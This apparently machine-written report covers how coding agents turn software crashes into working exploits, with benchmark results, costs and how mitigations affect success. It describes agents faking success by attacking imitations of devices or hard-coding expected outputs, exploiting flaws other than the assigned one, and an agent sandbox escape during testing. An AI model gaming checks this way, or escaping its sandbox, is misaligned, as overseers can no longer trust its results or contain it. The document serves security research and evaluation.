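# Coding agents that test and refine exploits on their own, and the line between demonstration and weapon

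## Demonstrations, weapons and coding agents

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Some exploits are demonstrations that only show a flaw exists, while others are weapons that break into systems. Security researchers publish demonstrations fairly freely but are much more cautious with weapons, and rules on what AI systems may write have often followed the same division. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer and act on the results, make this division harder to maintain because they can do much of the work of turning a demonstration into a weapon.

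### From a crash to a weapon

In a hypothetical case, a photo-printing company runs a program that opens the pictures its customers upload. Each file begins with the picture's dimensions, and the program sets aside memory based on them without checking that the picture fits. A tester feeds the program thousands of damaged files, and one of them makes it write past the end of that memory and crash.

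That file is a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw and does nothing more. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) describes it as a test that shows a program violating a security property in isolation, often using a tool that forces a crash whenever the program touches memory it should not. The crash alone does not show how serious the flaw is for the printing company. The test may run with privileges that no attacker would have, other defenses may block an attack, and some flaws, such as one that exposes a single stray byte, are hard to use on their own.

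The tester now writes a short script that produces the damaged file, notes which version of the program it affects, and sends both to the developers. The script lets someone else reproduce the crash. It is a proof of concept, or code that shows a flaw is real, though people use the term for anything from a crash to a full exploit in a test setting. For *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 public databases. About two thirds relied on code, and the rest gave an input or a list of steps to carry out by hand. In *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) note that public proofs of concept tend to crash or hang the target and often do not convert directly into weapons.

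A working exploit turns the flaw into a security breach, such as running commands without permission. The crash showed that the program writes where it should not, but an attacker needs it to write chosen data to a useful location. Practitioners call each partial ability gained along the way a primitive, such as reading or altering memory that should be out of reach. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), an AI system modeled on the habits of human experts, splits the job into reproducing and understanding the flaw, finding out which primitives it provides, and combining them into an attack. For the printing program, the finished exploit is a picture that makes the tester's own copy run a command the tester chose.

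Whether an exploit works outside the setting where it was developed depends partly on mitigations, the defenses built into software or an operating system that make flaws harder to exploit. One common mitigation randomizes where a program's code and data sit in memory, so that an exploit can't rely on fixed locations. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can turn known flaws into exploits, describes an agent that extended a crash in a browser component into a working exploit while several mitigations were off. With the mitigations back on, the agent no longer succeeded.

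A weaponized exploit is a working exploit made reliable on real targets and combined with a harmful payload and a means of delivery. For example, a malicious picture uploaded to a company's website would have to take over live servers whose versions and settings the attacker may not be able to inspect. It would also have to carry a payload, such as code that encrypts customer records for ransom, and get through the upload page without setting off an alarm. *AutoEG* (2026), a paper on attacks on web applications, makes a similar distinction between proofs of concept, which researchers usually study with access to the source code, and exploits, which must reliably trigger the flaw in a running application seen only from outside. The standard examples of weaponized exploits are WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading programs from 2017 that Suciu and colleagues say infected millions of computers.

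Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, call an exploit weaponized once someone has built it into a ready-made attack toolkit, a lower bar than the one above. They found that attackers exploited 3.7% of 25,159 vulnerabilities published between mid-2016 and mid-2018 within a year. The share was 16.5% where a proof of concept was public and 37.1% where a toolkit included the exploit. These figures don't establish that publication caused the attacks, since a flaw that interests researchers probably interests criminals too. Still, the stages seem related to the likelihood of attack, though most flaws saw no recorded attack even at the toolkit stage.

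CVSS, the industry's severity scale, formerly graded exploit code as unproven, proof of concept, functional or high. Jacobs and colleagues observed that few organizations used these grades, which someone had to update by judgment. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*, version 4 has values for no known code, for a proof of concept and for observed attacks. A working exploit that nobody has yet used appears to fall under "proof of concept", so the scale no longer separates a proof of concept from a functional exploit, a distinction that people writing rules for AI models have tried to make.

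### Why defenders need demonstrations

Everything up to the working exploit is also routine defensive work, partly because defenders need to judge how severe a flaw is. Suciu and colleagues point out that experts advising on which patches to install first initially left out the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya later used. They add that building an exploit proves a flaw is exploitable, but failing to build one proves very little. A company with several hundred open flaws and a small staff has good reason to want them tested this way.

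Demonstrations also persuade the people who maintain the software. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. His talk on AI-written reports, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examined a polished submission in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was invented and the crash never happened. Such submissions were part of the reason curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports early in 2026. GitHub, the code-hosting company, still pays for reports, but according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), a complete submission must now include a working proof of concept that shows concrete security impact. A crash alone may well not meet that requirement, so the rule encourages honest reporters to build something closer to an exploit.

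By September 2026 maintainers were struggling less with nonsense reports than with the number of genuine findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had gone from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Stenberg finds the newer reports good at identifying bugs but weaker at judging whether a bug matters for security, and says each one takes hours to days to assess. Reporters can do some of that work before sending a report. In a pilot described in Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

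The third use is checking repairs. A developer who has the damaged picture can open it in the patched program and see whether it still causes a crash, but this tests only one route of attack. Shakevsky and colleagues cite a remote-login program whose flaw gave attackers full control of more than 212,000 devices exposed to the internet. The patch did not filter its input thoroughly enough, and a second flaw that bypassed it was disclosed four weeks after the first. Testing a repair properly means trying variations on the original attack, which requires the defender to write more exploits.

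Defenders know that reproducers (code that triggers a bug) are hazardous. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* warns reporters that maintainers almost always need further information and testing from them. For some reports, though, it asks them not to post a reproducer publicly, and to mention only that one exists so that maintainers can request it privately.

### The labor between text and harm

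When language models only answered in text, the line between demonstration and weapon still seemed workable. A University of Maryland programming course describes three generations of AI coding tools, and in the first, the user copies code from a chat window and pastes it elsewhere. A chat model could write an exploit for the printing program but could not test it. A person had to set up a copy of the program, run the code, work out why it failed, adapt it to the company's servers and deliver it. The text could not cause harm until someone did this work, which was an argument for leniency that providers' rules came to reflect. A novice who received a crash file was still far from an attack, and an expert who could do the remaining work had less need of the model.

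The best evidence of how much labor this took comes from Dang and colleagues, who had researchers with at least three years in security try to reproduce 150 known flaws from public reports. The researchers reproduced 42 using the reports alone and another 76 with further effort. They could not reproduce the remaining 32, mostly because they could no longer assemble the software the flaw needed. Each flaw took about 3 hours if the report contained code and 5.5 if it described steps, not counting the time to set up a test machine. Across the whole collection, only 58% of reports gave the steps for triggering the flaw, and fewer than 1% included evidence of what success looked like. These figures cover only reproduction, the first stage in turning a crash into a weapon.

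The barrier did little against attackers who had both skill and patience. Suciu and colleagues mention that a public proof of concept for a 2018 Windows flaw set off real attacks within two days. Chat models were also reducing the labor before anyone gave them tools. In the reproduction study, a chat model helped with 49 of the 76 flaws that the researchers rescued. It filled in details missing from the report, explained error messages or rewrote old code for a modern system. For one notorious Linux flaw, a researcher pasted in an error message and learned that the problem was the version of the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. The whole job took an hour and a half. The model did much of the diagnosis, while the researcher relayed messages between it and the machine.

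### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model given tools to read and write files, run commands and act on the results over many steps, so a person no longer has to carry text between the model and the computer. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the harness. The model still produces only text, as Bolin (2026) explains of OpenAI's agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Some of that text is a tool call, a request in a set format to run a particular command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again.

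Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example from everyday debugging. The user's only input is one sentence asking the company's agent, Claude Code, to fix the failing tests in one file. The model issues a tool call to run `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the relevant files, edits one and calls for the same command again. All three tests now pass, so the model reports the fix and stops.

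An agent can use the same arrangement to develop exploits as well as repair code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command its user could run from the terminal, and a harness handles an exploit like any other program that runs, prints output and succeeds or fails. Wang and colleagues ran their exploitation tests on ordinary commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, without adding special tools. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on agents built for security work and concluded that researchers had learned to make agents act before learning to limit the agents' authority or audit their behavior.

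Someone with a chat model could use the damaged picture as evidence of a flaw but still had a long list of chores to do before having a working exploit. An agent can start from the same picture, then write, run and revise an exploit without further help. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* relayed Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had turned recently disclosed flaws in the Firefox browser and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. An agent may not even need the crash file. Madhavapeddy (2026), who had been handling security problems in several open-source projects, wrote that agents could now produce an exploit from the mere rumor of a bug. That is one maintainer's experience and not a measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats the demonstration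 as the harmless part.

A rule that allows a crash file but not an exploit is based on the assumption that a person has to do the work of turning one into the other. Once a coding agent does that work, it is unclear what the line between them marks.

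## How an agent refines an exploit without human steps

### One pass through the loop

To turn a crash into a working exploit, a coding agent needs the program's source code or its binary (the compiled form that a computer runs), a running copy of the program, and either an input that triggers the flaw or an advisory (the public notice that describes it). Wang and colleagues gave their agents nearly all of this, including the source code, the binary, a triggering input and a short description of the flaw. They withheld the patch, which would have pointed to the cause.

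The agent then works in a cycle. Suppose it has the damaged picture and a copy of the photo-printing program. It opens the picture in the program, reads the crash report and guesses at the cause, for example that one number in the file determines how far the program writes past the end of its memory. To test the guess, the agent writes a script to produce a picture with a different number, then opens that picture and checks what changed. If the script has a bug, the error message usually shows where, and the agent fixes it. If the script works but the crash stays the same, the guess was probably wrong and the agent needs another.

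Between attempts the agent has to reset the program, because a copy that has crashed or holds leftovers from earlier attempts can give misleading results. Wang and colleagues let agents do this by sending a request to a control server. Successful exploits by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took an average of about 220 calls to the model.

An agent can run this test-and-refine loop unattended only if it has an accurate copy of the target, an automatic test of success, and enough time and tokens (the small pieces of text that providers count to measure a model's use).

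### A faithful copy of the target

In 2025 agents often failed because they could not get the target running properly. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) screened 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 recent flaws in web applications. Given source code and a description of each flaw, the most successful pairing of agent and model reproduced 22.5% of the flaws, with three tries at each. When the researchers did the earlier steps themselves and gave the agent the flaw's exact location, the same pairing wrote code that ran without errors in 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21%.

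The pairing's success depended heavily on how complicated the application was. It reproduced 63% of one class of flaws in JavaScript libraries, which only needed installing, but none of the flaws in database queries, where the agent had to set up a database and other services first. Logging in was another obstacle. In a separate test on 12 database flaws, the pairing triggered 67% when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when it had to log in by itself and 8% when it had no login information. The researchers had barred the agents from using a browser, so these figures may understate what the agents could have done with ordinary tools.

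Since then, models have improved, and researchers have built systems in which agents prepare the test environment as well as the exploit. In *NICE* (2026), an agent receives a CVE number, the public identifier of a known flaw, and tries to rebuild the affected software in a virtual machine and trigger the flaw there. An average attempt took 62 minutes and cost $0.73. Dang and colleagues left out this sort of preparation when they timed people reproducing a flaw.

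Devices are much harder to recreate for testing than software that anyone can install. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in routers, cameras and similar equipment. The agents had to find each device's built-in software, unpack it and run it on a computer that often had a different kind of processor. Even with three tries at each of the 150 combinations of model and flaw, they triggered the flaw in the real software for only 8.

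In 45% of runs, the agent wrote its own imitation of the device, including the flaw, and attacked that. The results often looked convincing, with valid crashes and coherent reports, but they showed nothing about the real device. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the device's software was unavailable and built an imitation. In the other run, it checked the manufacturer's download servers and found the software there. GLM-5.2 did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly because it kept looking for the software, according to He and colleagues. Stronger models have appeared since, but He and colleagues found that a stronger model does not necessarily build fewer imitations.

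### An automatic test of success

When no person is there to inspect the target and judge whether an exploit worked, an agent needs a signal of success that it can't easily fake. Wang and colleagues used a common method, placing a random secret where only a successful attack can reach it and having the agent submit what it finds. Shakevsky and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic check turns proving a flaw exploitable into a search problem. The agent can keep generating candidates and discarding the failures without human review.

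An agent can also use the check's results to revise its next attempt. In *Ulysses* (2026), a system for attacking test copies of web applications, these results cover eight kinds of effect, including stolen data and commands run without permission. *Ulysses* runs the target and the checker on a separate machine from the agent, and uses random secrets so that the agent can't pass by guessing.

If the test is weak, agents may pass it without exploiting anything. *PoC-Gym* (2026) had a language model write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. Many looked valid when they ran, but a record of which code had executed showed that they never used the flaw. Some had the expected result written into them, and others simulated the vulnerable code. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) describes a precaution against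 similar cheating. If the flaw is supposed to let an attacker run commands, the system rejects any exploit that runs the command directly.

Even retrieving a well-hidden secret doesn't prove that an agent used the flaw it was assigned. Wang and colleagues found that agents often broke in through a different one, so they had a second AI agent read the record of each apparent success. Break-ins through other flaws failed as tests of the assigned flaw, but they would still have been useful to an attacker.

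An agent that gets no useful feedback may misjudge why its attempt failed. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent sent malformed requests to a web application and saw no effect. The agent took this as evidence that the application had defenses and kept sending requests with the same mistake.

### A budget of time and tokens

The loop has no natural end when the agent keeps failing, because failure to build an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. Developers therefore set limits. *NICE* allowed each attempt 90 minutes, 400 calls to the model, 5 million tokens and $2, and some attempts reached the limit on time or calls. Without such limits, an agent could keep spending money on small variations of an idea that can't work.

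A token or time limit that is too low cuts off attempts that would have succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute found that performance was still rising at the highest limits it used, which were 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. More time does not help every model. When Wang and colleagues extended their limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour.

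An agent can use much of its budget pursuing the wrong idea. In a separate test against real software, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 could search widely but did not produce a complete exploit. The main bottleneck was judgment, including deciding which leads deserved sustained work and recognizing which bugs could only crash a program.

### Two ways to organize the work

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the group behind the 2025 web study, designed a system around this problem of judgment. In *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, they argue that earlier agents wasted effort by responding to every failure the same way. An exploit can fail because its code is broken or because the attack strategy is wrong, and debugging only helps with broken code.

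Cve2PoC reads the advisory and the source code, plans an attack, then writes an exploit and runs it. After a failure, a language model separately scores how well the code ran and how close the attack came to triggering the flaw. If the plan looks sound, the system repairs or rewrites the code, which the researchers call the tactical loop. If the attack is making no progress, the system makes a new plan, which is the strategic loop. It also makes a new plan after several repairs without progress, whatever the scores.

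The system needed five attempts to exploit one flaw in a small JavaScript library. The first reached the vulnerable code but did not have the intended effect, so the system kept the plan and adjusted the input. The second could not find the library, so the system rewrote its code. The next two failed because of problems with the test environment, and the system made a new plan after each. For the fifth, it switched to an environment that was already configured, and the exploit worked. The last obstacle was an ordinary setup problem, similar to those that had stopped agents in 2025.

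Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript libraries, with a limit of ten minutes each. The rate fell to 53.7% without the planning stage and to 59.7% when the system retried after failures without diagnosing them. On another 230 flaws in three programming languages, Cve2PoC reached 54.3%, while OpenHands, the most successful agent in the web study, reached 22.2% with the same model. Those 230 flaws came with ready-made environments, so the result doesn't show that agents had learned to deal with complex ones. The success rates may also be somewhat too high, because Cve2PoC's exploits print their own success messages, which are weaker evidence than a secret recovered from the target.

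The system does not depend on the most capable models. It succeeded on 77% of a sample of 100 JavaScript flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and on 68% with a much smaller open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware.

AXE divides the work among three agents. A planning agent proposes attacks and tracks which ones have failed. When it needs to know how the application works, it asks a second agent, which can only inspect the source code. A third agent carries out the attack on a running copy. Automated tests then check for consequences, such as a changed database or a file the attacker should not have been able to read, and the planner uses the result in its next proposal.

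AXE receives the general type of flaw and the lines of code where it is thought to be, but no advisory or existing exploit. It exploited 12 of 40 critical flaws in web applications (30%). A single agent with the same information exploited 7 (17.5%), and AXE without the source code or these clues exploited 4 (10%). Dividing the work among agents seems to have helped, though a difference of five flaws is weak evidence. Having the source code and clues made a larger difference.

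Sajadi and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is old by 2026 standards, so AXE's success rate is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Its failures are more informative. The researchers traced 19 of the 25 failures to the planner and only 4 to the agent that carried out the attacks. In one case, the application's replies showed that its current settings blocked the attack, but the planner kept ordering the same attack instead of first looking for a way to change them. OpenAI found a similar weakness in GPT-5.5, a much newer model.

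Both systems separate choosing an attack from carrying it out. It is unclear how much today's strongest models need this separation. Wang and colleagues got working exploits from ordinary commercial coding agents, which suggests that a capable model can do much of the planning and diagnosis within a single loop.

### From a harmless error to code execution

One of those exploits targeted V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.4 received a brief description of a flaw and a five-line test that triggered it. Google's automated testing had reported the flaw in October 2025, after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have memorized a solution. The test crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks for developers. In the version ordinary users run, it produced a harmless error message.

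GPT-5.4 first confirmed that the test did not damage memory in the ordinary version. It then found that the flaw's trigger was more general than the test indicated, and wrote a new input that made the ordinary version read memory it should not. After checking that this worked, it tried a shortcut to the secret on the remote target, but the shortcut failed.

The agent went back to extending its access, moving from reading a small area of memory to reading memory throughout the program. It used what it found to control what the program did next, which let it run a protected command that revealed the secret. It sent the finished exploit to the remote target and got the secret back, and a separate AI agent confirmed that the exploit used the intended flaw.

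GPT-5.4 did this only when several standard defenses were off. When Wang and colleagues turned them back on, randomized memory locations made the model's calculations unreliable, and sandboxes, which limit what a compromised component can reach, blocked the later stages. The defenses were less effective against Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, which still exploited 17 of the 38 V8 flaws it had exploited without them. However, these tests ran V8 alone rather than in a complete browser.

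By August 2026, OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). An attacker could have combined the flaws to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. Google has since fixed the problem. Researchers were involved, so the case doesn't show how far the model would have got by itself.

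### What people no longer have to do

Agents now run the exploit, diagnose failures and retry, which chat models left to their users. They also reset the target and check whether the attack succeeded. They decide when to abandon an approach, though often badly, and can set up the test copy when the software is easy to obtain and install. AXE also writes the report, and for 11 of its 12 successful exploits, the instructions it produced were good enough to repeat the attack in a fresh environment. In most of these experiments, people still chose the target and supplied the starting materials.

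Very little of this work is specific to hacking. A developer's agent fixing the photo-printing program would also open the damaged picture, read the crash report, trace the fault through the source code, make a change and run the program again. It would use the same command line, compiler and debugger (a tool for inspecting a program as it runs). The main difference is that the developer's agent stops when a test passes, while the agent building an exploit stops when it recovers the secret. Nie and colleagues also note that realistic software engineering and security tasks both require an agent to understand a large body of code and revise its work repeatedly.

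The 2025 web study offers some evidence that the skills overlap too. One of its three finalists, CAI, was built for security work but made little use of its specialist exploitation tools. Liu and colleagues got their best results from OpenHands, an agent built for general programming.

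## How often the loop succeeds, and at what cost

GPT-5.4's V8 exploit was one success in ExploitGym, a test in which Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt at each of 898 flaws that developers had already fixed. Earlier tests of exploitation had at most 200 tasks, and many of those were puzzles from hacking competitions.

### The ExploitGym test

The collection includes 520 flaws in userspace software, meaning ordinary programs and libraries such as the video tool FFmpeg. Another 185 are in V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of the userspace flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds damaged input to software to make it crash.

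To read the secret, an agent had to run code with privileges that the target's security rules denied it. In the kernel tasks, for example, it started as a restricted user in a virtual machine and needed kernel privileges to open the disk that held the secret. Recovering the secret therefore proved code execution, one of the most serious results of an attack. Agents got no credit for lesser gains, such as reading memory that should have been inaccessible.

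A second AI agent then judged whether the exploit had used the assigned flaw. The researchers compared two such judges with their own reading of 58 successful runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two runs, the Claude judge wrongly accepted an exploit of a different flaw. Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview with only the Claude judge, so those two models' totals may be slightly too high.

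Each attempt could last up to two hours. Under their programs for approved researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block such requests. The results therefore show what the models can do, which is more than ordinary customers could get. Because of their training, GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23.

The table gives results with standard mitigations off, except in the column for exploits that still worked with them on. The last column is calculated from the researchers' cost estimates, which do not include Mythos Preview.

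| Model | Exploited the assigned flaw | Got the secret by any route | Still succeeded with defenses on | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 | $9.02 | $675 |
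| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | $3.40 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 13% and GPT-5.4 6%. No other model reached 2%. A perfect score may be impossible, because the researchers did not have a proven exploit for every task and some flaws may only cause a crash.

The models differed most on the kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one. Many programs share the kernel's memory, so an agent has trouble predicting where data will sit in it, and some kernel flaws depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control. A kernel crash also leaves little information the agent can use to refine its exploit.

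A low score didn't always mean a model lacked the skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and the records of its attempts show that it often decided a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

### Breaking in through a different flaw

GPT-5.5 recovered the secret 210 times, but in 90 of those it used a flaw other than the one it had been given. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of its 226 successes. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw while studying the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw would not work and searched the program for another, by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by generating malformed inputs.

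Wang and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent exploits the assigned flaw, because defenders often need to know how serious a particular bug is. When an agent exploits a different flaw instead, it complicates rules about exploit code, since someone who gives an agent a crash file to assess may get back an exploit for something else.

They also make the ranking of the two leading models less certain. Mythos Preview is well ahead on assigned flaws but only 16 secrets ahead overall. Wang and colleagues gave it a file of instructions that the other models did not receive, although Anthropic's account of the test describes the prompts as identical. The gap between these two models and the rest is too large for such details to explain.

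### Defenses and time

The researchers then enabled standard mitigations and reran each model on the tasks it had solved without them. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157 (29%), GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 (18%), GPT-5.4 on three of 54, and the weaker models on none of theirs.

The mitigations protected some kinds of software better than others. Mythos Preview kept 25 of its 107 exploits in userspace software, about half the share it kept in V8. GPT-5.5 did relatively well in the kernel, where it kept 8 of 22. These are small numbers from single reruns, and a live system would usually have other protections. Even so, the mitigations are less effective against better models, since they stopped every exploit from Opus 4.6 but only somewhat over two thirds of those from Mythos Preview.

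Extra time also helped the stronger model, Mythos Preview, more than it helped Opus 4.6. In the six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 stopped improving early, at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview's progress had not clearly leveled off by the end. The two-hour results therefore understate what Mythos Preview can do. They probably understate GPT-5.5 too, since it ran out of time on 36% of its tasks.

### The price of a working exploit

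A successful attempt by GPT-5.5 cost $22.99 on average. Nobody could buy exploits at that price, however, because there is no way to know in advance which attempts will succeed. The full cost of GPT-5.5's 120 exploits includes the 778 attempts that failed:

898 × $34.55 ÷ 120 ≈ $259 per exploit

GPT-5.5 failed between six and seven times for every success. Each failure cost about $36, more than a success, probably because the agent often kept going until time ran out.

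The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 898 × $25.43 ÷ 54, or about $423. GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt ($35 instead of $25) but less per exploit, because it failed less often. Choosing a model by the cost of its successful attempts alone would be a mistake. A successful attempt by Opus 4.6 cost $8, but each exploit cost about $1,300 once the failures are included.

The cost also depends on what the buyer wants. GPT-5.5's cost falls to about $148 if any route into the program will do, and rises to very roughly $1,500 if the defenses are on. The higher figure assumes that attempts cost about the same and that the model would still fail the tasks it failed without defenses. None of these figures covers finding the flaw, preparing the test copy or making the exploit reliable on other people's machines.

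These figures are also averages over a mixed collection. An attacker who wants to break into a system, and for whom any system will do, can pick easy targets and pay less. One who needs to exploit a particular flaw may succeed on the first attempt for $23 or spend thousands of dollars on a flaw that can't be exploited.

### What repeated attempts add

In its August 2026 report on a sandbox escape by agents during this benchmark, OpenAI said that 198 ExploitGym tasks remained unsolved by any model after many attempts. That implies at least one model had solved each of the other 700.

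The difference between 700 and Mythos Preview's 157 doesn't measure how much more capable agents have become. The 157 is the score of one model with one two-hour attempt per task, while the 700 pools different models and many attempts, counting a task if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a 10% chance of exploiting a certain flaw each time it tries, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice an agent may repeat the same mistake, so the gain from retrying is likely to be smaller.

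Pooling the models' results made a large difference in the original study too. The best model solved 157 tasks, but all the models together solved 239, counting the six-hour runs. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on somewhat different flaws, with 56 that only Mythos Preview exploited and 26 that only GPT-5.5 did.

The larger number is still useful. If OpenAI counted solutions the same way as Wang and colleagues, at least 700 of the flaws are exploitable with defenses off, and most of the failures in the original study were on tasks that can be solved. The larger number may also be closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, since an attacker can try more than once. At GPT-5.5's average price, 20 attempts at one flaw would cost about $690.

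### Anthropic's Firefox tests

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the company couldn't publish the details. A test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched gave outsiders more concrete evidence.

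The model started with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It worked on SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine, in a setup that imitated part of the browser but left out its sandbox and other defenses. It had to choose a promising crash and develop an exploit that could copy a secret file. It made five attempts per group, or 250 in all.

Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 2. The blogger harshitrathod (2026) says those 2 came from several hundred earlier attempts under less controlled conditions, which would make the comparison loose. But hugobowne, in *Firefox 147*, gives success rates of 72.4% and 0.8% on the formal test, which is also 181 and 2 out of 250.

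According to harshitrathod, almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the run had started from. Mythos Preview very consistently recognized and exploited the best opportunities, but the test is much weaker evidence of how it would do with an ordinary crash. ExploitGym is better evidence of that, and the model succeeded there 17% of the time.

Anthropic also tested how quickly Mythos Preview could work backwards from a security patch. Many organizations take days or weeks to install patches, and in the meantime anyone can study a published patch for clues to the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave the model 18 Firefox flaws and had it try to trigger each one 50 times. Mythos Preview triggered seven of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8 each did so for only one.

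Mythos Preview then turned the crashes into exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). It also crashed Windows with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and built 8 distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. These exploits cost roughly $2,000 each. That is well above GPT-5.5's $259 on ExploitGym, but Mythos Preview first had to work out the flaw from the patch, and it was an expensive model.

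### Browser flaws and smart contracts

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported Anthropic's results on ExploitGym and two other benchmarks. Its authors work at Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. For ExploitBench, however, the company gave its transcripts to the benchmark's creators, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, who verified the results.

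ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8. Unlike ExploitGym, it gives the agent the patch, which helps it find the cause, but it also leaves the main defenses on. It measures 16 abilities in five tiers, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker wants. Software checks each ability, and for the higher tiers it replays the exploit with memory arranged in different ways, so an agent can't pass by hard-coding an address that worked once.

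Each agent had three attempts at each flaw, with 300 turns per attempt. In a second version, the harness also prompted agents to continue if they stopped early. Every model could trigger the flaws, but they differed in how well they could exploit them, especially when they had to get past the V8 sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could do this reliably. It achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model achieved it on any with the same harness. One other model achieved it on 2 flaws with a proprietary harness.

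One of these exploits, from Mythos Preview, worked almost every time, while public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with another expert and dismissed it as too complex. This is only one example, but reliability matters in turning a working exploit into a weapon because an attacker may get just one chance.

The Decoder reported in *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* that Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin but was very expensive to run.

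The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Cheng and colleagues chose 12 that attackers had exploited after January 1, 2026, too late for the details to appear in the models' training data. The agent had to find the flaw itself and steal the funds in a simulation, with eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. With so few contracts, a single one holding a lot of money can change the total substantially, so the dollar figure is a poor measure of skill. Exploiting all 12 is better evidence, particularly since the agents started without a crash or a description of the flaw.

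Some earlier results had made Mythos Preview look less exceptional. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, argues that many of the older tests were too easy to separate the two, and that some skeptics had judged an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It concludes from the harder benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploitation ability.

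### Where the newest models stand

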